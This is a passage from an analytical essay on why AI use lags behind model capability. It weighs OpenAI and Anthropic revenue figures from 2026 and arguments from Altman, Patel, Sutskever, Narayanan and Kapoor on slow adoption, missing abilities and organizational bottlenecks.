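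Anthropic counts partner sales in a way that raises its revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it would probably still be ahead without that advantage. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40%, the increase from $50 billion to $70 billion, gives $14 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier.

The evidence from 2026 on the frozen-model argument is mixed. Nobody tested it properly, because OpenAI released several better models during the year. The growth from $20 billion to $50 billion could have come from those models, from people catching up with what GPT-5.2 could already do, or from both. The Information's source credited the strong third quarter to newer models and enterprise products.

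October and November came closer to a test of whether OpenAI's revenue can grow a great deal without better models. Its newest model had disappointed people, and its leaders said more ability was unused than ever. Revenue might have kept growing under those conditions, but it stalled. However, two months is a short time, and OpenAI's rivals were still improving their models. The stall is evidence against unused ability being a dependable source of growth for OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about whether that ability exists.

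GPT-6.2 can't explain the whole stall either. OpenAI released it in November, so its reception can't have held back sales in October. But the reports give revenue only at the start and end of the two months, so it may have risen in October and fallen back in November.

The stall counts more against the compute explanation. Landymore reported that insiders attributed the flat revenue to customers who hadn't increased their spending, and a company with more demand than it can meet doesn't usually have that problem. Neither account mentions OpenAI turning customers away. OpenAI may not have added much compute in those months, and nobody has reported that its servers are idle, so the result Altman said would worry him hasn't been shown. But the compute shortage he described in December 2025 probably wasn't the main limit on sales a year later.

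Anthropic, in contrast, looks short of compute. In the third quarter it bought capacity on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term deals, and Nolan reported that the company mainly blamed these purchases for its $567 million operating loss. Some of that compute may have gone into training, but a company has little reason to pay a premium for servers at short notice unless it needs them urgently.

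Anthropic's growth also shows that inertia varies among customers. Anthropic sold to the same slow-moving economy as OpenAI, and its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Many companies evidently changed how they work within months once a product suited them. OpenAI could reply that the users were mostly programmers, the one group Altman had already described as quick to adopt AI. In that case, OpenAI's shortfall against Anthropic is due more to competition for those customers than to everyone else's habits.

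The stall is not evidence for or against the idea that users keep most of the value. Rivals' cheaper or better models could be limiting what OpenAI can charge, but none of the reports gives OpenAI's prices or the number of customers it lost.

OpenAI answered that it is "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". It added that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly" and that its annualized enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter. The third quarter ended before the stall began, so the enterprise figure doesn't cover it. If advertising grew quickly in October and November while total revenue stayed flat, either advertising is still very small or something else shrank.

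The remark about early stages repeats the overhang claim in words suited to investors. It may well be true, but OpenAI could have given the same answer if revenue had doubled or halved, and it didn't say when the potential should start to show up in sales.

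## Slow adoption or missing abilities: why use lags behind

Altman first blamed people's habits for most of the unused ability, and later put more of the blame on the product. In December 2025 he told Kantrowitz that, if GDPval's scores were right, seven times out of ten office workers would be at least as happy with GPT-5.2's output as with a person's, so they should be using it a lot. But they were used to asking the junior analyst to make the slides, and he said the habit was "stickier than I thought it was". He said he too still worked in much the same way, although he knew he could use AI much more.

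Habit is a real obstacle, but a manager may also have a good reason to keep asking the analyst, even when the model usually does as well as a professional. Suppose the slides take the analyst three hours, and checking the model's version takes the manager half an hour longer than checking the analyst's. If the model's slides are good enough 70% of the time and the analyst does the rest, the model saves 2.1 analyst hours on average. But if the manager's time costs four times as much as the analyst's, the extra checking costs as much as two analyst hours, and the firm gains almost nothing. At 84.9%, GPT-5.5's GDPval score, the saving rises to about 2.5 hours, so the firm gains about half an hour of analyst time even if nobody's habits change. These costs are invented, and slides that lose a GDPval comparison may still be usable.

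By February 2026 Altman was talking more about tools. In the TBPN interview he said that 10% more polish now makes a very large difference, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman on Codex 5.3, the Frontier platform* (2026). His example was the desktop version of Codex, whose popularity had surprised him. With it, people who aren't professional programmers don't have to set up a programming environment.

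In August Altman gave both explanations in an interview with David Senra. Senra asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. Altman doubted it because "the economy just has so much inertia", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and now thought "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He recalled that people kept going to Blockbuster's video shops after Netflix began sending DVDs by post. He also said AI had not had its "iPhone moment", when a product changes how people use the technology, and called this "mostly a product failure". He said most of what the iPhone needed already existed around 2003, when he owned a Palm Treo, an early smartphone.

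The two comparisons imply different reasons for low use. Blockbuster's customers had a working alternative and were slow to switch, while Treo owners were still waiting for a good phone. If AI today is more like the Treo, people who barely use it are responding sensibly to a poor product, and time alone won't lead them to use it more.

Altman's handling of his own email shows how hard the causes are to separate. He has the best models and needs nobody's permission to use them, yet he told Senra that he still scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open. He attributed this to an ingrained sense that such chores are what work is. It may also be that a chief executive can't yet trust an agent to answer investors alone. In December he had said he wanted to tell an AI each morning what he hoped to get done, and have it deal with everyone it could and update him every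 few hours. The AI would need good judgment about whom to put off and what to promise, so part of the product failure may be a missing ability.

### The companies that saw no return

Kantrowitz cited MIT when he mentioned businesses that got no return on AI, and Altman said the finding didn't seem right to him. Kantrowitz was almost certainly referring to *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA. The report draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

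The report's most famous result is that about 5% of AI pilots led to rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority stalled with little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Fortune's *MIT report* (2025) spread that result but described the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, which doesn't match the original report.

The 5% is weak evidence about the models Altman was discussing. Challapally and colleagues did their research between January and June 2025, before GPT-5, used a non-random sample, and called their findings preliminary. Even GPT-5 lost most of its GDPval comparisons, so the older models in these pilots would probably have done no better. A pilot that saves each lawyer in a firm twenty minutes a day may be worthwhile even if the savings never show up in the accounts.

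Evidence from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has the opposite bias, since businesses that tell him they would pay ten times the price are probably among the company's happiest customers, though both groups can be telling the truth.

Challapally and colleagues blamed the failed pilots on a failure to build tools that adapt to a company's way of working, and ruled out "model IQ" as the cause, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). Project NANDA has a stake in this diagnosis because it develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn. The failures could reflect poor products, if a better application can supply the adaptation, or a missing ability, if the model itself can't learn from corrections. The report therefore supports both accounts, but gives little support to the idea that employees were merely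 set in their ways.

### "Cope"

Critics of the slow-adoption account think that learning is exactly what the models lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, put this most forcefully on December 2, two weeks before Altman's interview appeared. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse people use to avoid admitting that the models can't do most valuable work outside coding. His argument runs roughly as follows:

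1. Companies hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is costly.
2. An AI as able as a person would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and each new copy would be as good as the one the company had already tried.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would willingly spend trillions on such an AI.
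4. AI companies earn only a tiny fraction of that.
5. The models must therefore be far less capable than human knowledge workers.

Patel borrowed a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately. A truly humanlike AI should be able to do whatever they do.

Patel illustrated what models lack with a story about a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel argued that nobody wants to build a training programme for each small task in each laboratory. A person learns how one lab prepares its slides, then learns the next task, and most jobs consist of hundreds of such tasks. He thought models had no robust way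 to learn like this.

He overstated the gap when he said that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, too low. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly $30 billion of annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and 10,000 times that is $300 trillion, more than twice what the whole world produces in a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, for example, the factor was about 1,000. The two companies' latest figures add up to about $130 billion, which lowers the factor to about 230, but that is still an enormous gap, so his argument holds.

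The inference from ability to spending is weaker. Competition could make a humanlike AI very cheap, in which case companies might replace a great deal of labour without spending trillions. Immigrants also can't always use their skills right away. A surgeon who moves abroad may drive a taxi for years while getting a new licence, despite still being able to operate. Where the law or an insurer requires a qualified person, a capable AI could face the same delay. Employers also already know how to supervise immigrants and whom to hold responsible for a mistake, but they don't yet know how to do this with AI.

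Altman's best reply is that his claim is weaker than the one Patel disputes. Patel argues against the idea that models are already as good as employees. Altman claimed only that GPT-5.2 could do many well-specified tasks that people weren't giving it. A model that can't replace an employee can still be underused. Missing abilities could explain why AI companies don't earn trillions, while habits and poor products explain why they don't earn, say, twice as much as they do.

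The main disagreement is about how much a model is worth if it can't learn how a particular company works. The overhang is large if most of the value of office work comes from well-specified tasks. But if most of that value depends on what a worker has learned over the past six months, much of the overhang OpenAI describes doesn't exist.

### Good marks, little effect

A week before that essay, Patel (2025) interviewed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever found it confusing that models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect seemed "dramatically behind". He described asking a model to fix a bug and having it introduce a second one. When told about the second bug, the model brings back the first.

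Sutskever suggested that training could explain why models do well on tests but worse at other work. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks, grade the results and adjust the model towards what scored well. They choose the tasks, and because they want impressive results at launch, they may take ideas from the tests. If the model is also poor at applying its skills to new situations, it will do well on tests and similar work, and badly elsewhere. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well will probably have the better career.

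This would make OpenAI's measure of the gap too large, because some of the ability models show in tests wouldn't carry over to work. GDPval is less exposed to this problem than a programming contest, because its tasks come from real jobs. But OpenAI wrote the test and used the scores to advertise its models, so it had the motive Sutskever described. Patel noted in his essay that AI companies spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and model answers for the abilities that tests measure. Outsiders can't see how much of that material resembled GDPval.

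Sutskever's evidence was an anecdote about models that are now a year old. He also stood to gain from the idea that current methods fall short. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), and he was arguing that the field needed new research more than greater scale. Still, he predicted in the same interview that strong economic forces would spread AI through the economy and that people would feel the effects strongly.

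### What Altman conceded

In the same December interview, Altman accepted part of the rival account. He said OpenAI had started with consumers because its models had not been "robust and skilled enough for most enterprise uses" and were only then reaching that level. This conflicts with what he told Senra eight months later. If most businesses couldn't have used the earlier models well, inertia can't be the main reason GPT-4 failed to disrupt them in 2023.

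Altman also said that consumers mainly wanted something other than more intelligence, while enterprises "still do want more IQ". This sensible distinction limits the overhang among the customers who pay most, because a company with more intelligence than it can use has little reason to ask for a smarter model. Some departments may be asking for one while others ignore what they have, but Altman didn't say so.

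OpenAI branched out into consumer apps and media in 2025, partly to have a use for its chips if sales grew slowly. By July 2026 this sounded absurd to Altman, because the industry's revenue had grown more steeply than anyone expected, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. A month later he told Senra that the economy had more inertia than he expected. Both can be true if a minority of customers, above all programmers, bought far more than he foresaw and nearly everyone else bought less. The steep growth also weakens Patel's case a little. In December 2025 he expected models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and the two largest sellers have already passed $100 billion in annualized revenue.

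### What Patel changed his mind about

Patel still thinks missing abilities explain why use lags behind, but he now expects superintelligence sooner. Early in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He changed his forecast because AI had improved so fast at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, where a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI research offers many similar checks, so he expects models to automate it and then gain the abilities they lack.

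This reverses part of his old essay, where he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build a humanlike AI. But he still didn't accept Altman's explanation of low use. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated on November 24 that models' inability to learn limits their productivity. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

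GPT-6 Astra made the trailer that impressed Mollick, but an editor works on one programme for months and remembers what the host disliked last time. A user who sees the trailer will conclude that people underuse AI, while an employer who wants an editor will conclude that the same model can't do the job, and both may be right.

### Organizations as the limit

A third view is that AI's effects depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in abilities, even if models keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who call advanced AI transformative, defended this view on November 10 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* while announcing a nonprofit to study such bottlenecks. Two of them had made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet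 as "normal" technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing, and how regulators might redesign the process. Altman tends to describe inertia as something that fades over time. On their account, people have to remove it by changing individual trials and rules, so customers learning to write better prompts doesn't help much.

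Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has explained why this would hold even in an office with no regulator. In a note on Anthropic's use of AI, he argued that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole process. People can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify. They still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify, and the process can't move faster than they do.

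If writing code takes 30% of a software team's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the team finishes in 70% of the time, so its output rises by about 43%, however good the AI's code is. To double its output, the team would also have to speed up meetings, decisions and testing. For this reason, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

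This view partly supports both sides. The work in between may be slow because companies are badly organized, which someone like Altman or a good manager could hope to fix. But models also can't yet take over this work, which is close to what Patel has said all along. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

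### Evidence from heavy users

If habit is the main obstacle, people who have already changed their habits should be getting enormous benefits. AI companies are a good place to check this, because their staff know the models best and use the newest ones first.

In his essay on AI research, Patel reported that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most each went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 at the end. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would come to $1.75 million per person, more than almost any employer pays a programmer.

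Adoption this fast is hard to explain if organizations are generally slow to change. It fits Patel's claim that they quickly take on AI that can do their work. It also suggests that slower firms with similar work are missing out, as Altman believes. But even at Anthropic, Claude led only just over a quarter of the work, and none of the work reached the highest level of automation on the company's scale, as Narayanan pointed out. Some of that may be deliberate, since people who want to keep control of AI have reason to stay involved. The rest looks more like missing ability than habit. So Anthropic's experience supports both accounts, but slow adoption better explains the lag at other firms than the limited automation at Anthropic.

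Ordinary software companies offer a stricter test, because many of them now have AI write nearly all their code. Narayanan wrote that people had expected, a year earlier, that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once this happened. Teams now release software moderately faster, he wrote, but it is unclear whether their users are better off, and there are new worries about code quality, maintenance and burnout. He gave no figures for the gain, so this is an informed observation rather than a measurement. It still counts against the simplest form of the slow-adoption account, because these teams have adopted AI without seeing large gains. It favours the organizational explanation and the view that AI lacks abilities needed for the parts of the job other than coding.

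The clearest outside evidence for missing abilities comes from CRUX, a project in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others give AI agents long, messy tasks. For its first results on AI research, they had frontier agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which experts then reviewed. Kapoor and colleagues report that the reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. People's habits can't explain this, since the researchers left the whole job to the agents. Narayanan noted weaknesses in creativity and judgment, among other things, but thought later models might soon overcome them.

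Publishable research is a demanding standard that most office workers couldn't meet either, and the paper dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If an agent passes and laboratories still don't use it for such work, the laboratories will have the kind of overhang Altman describes.
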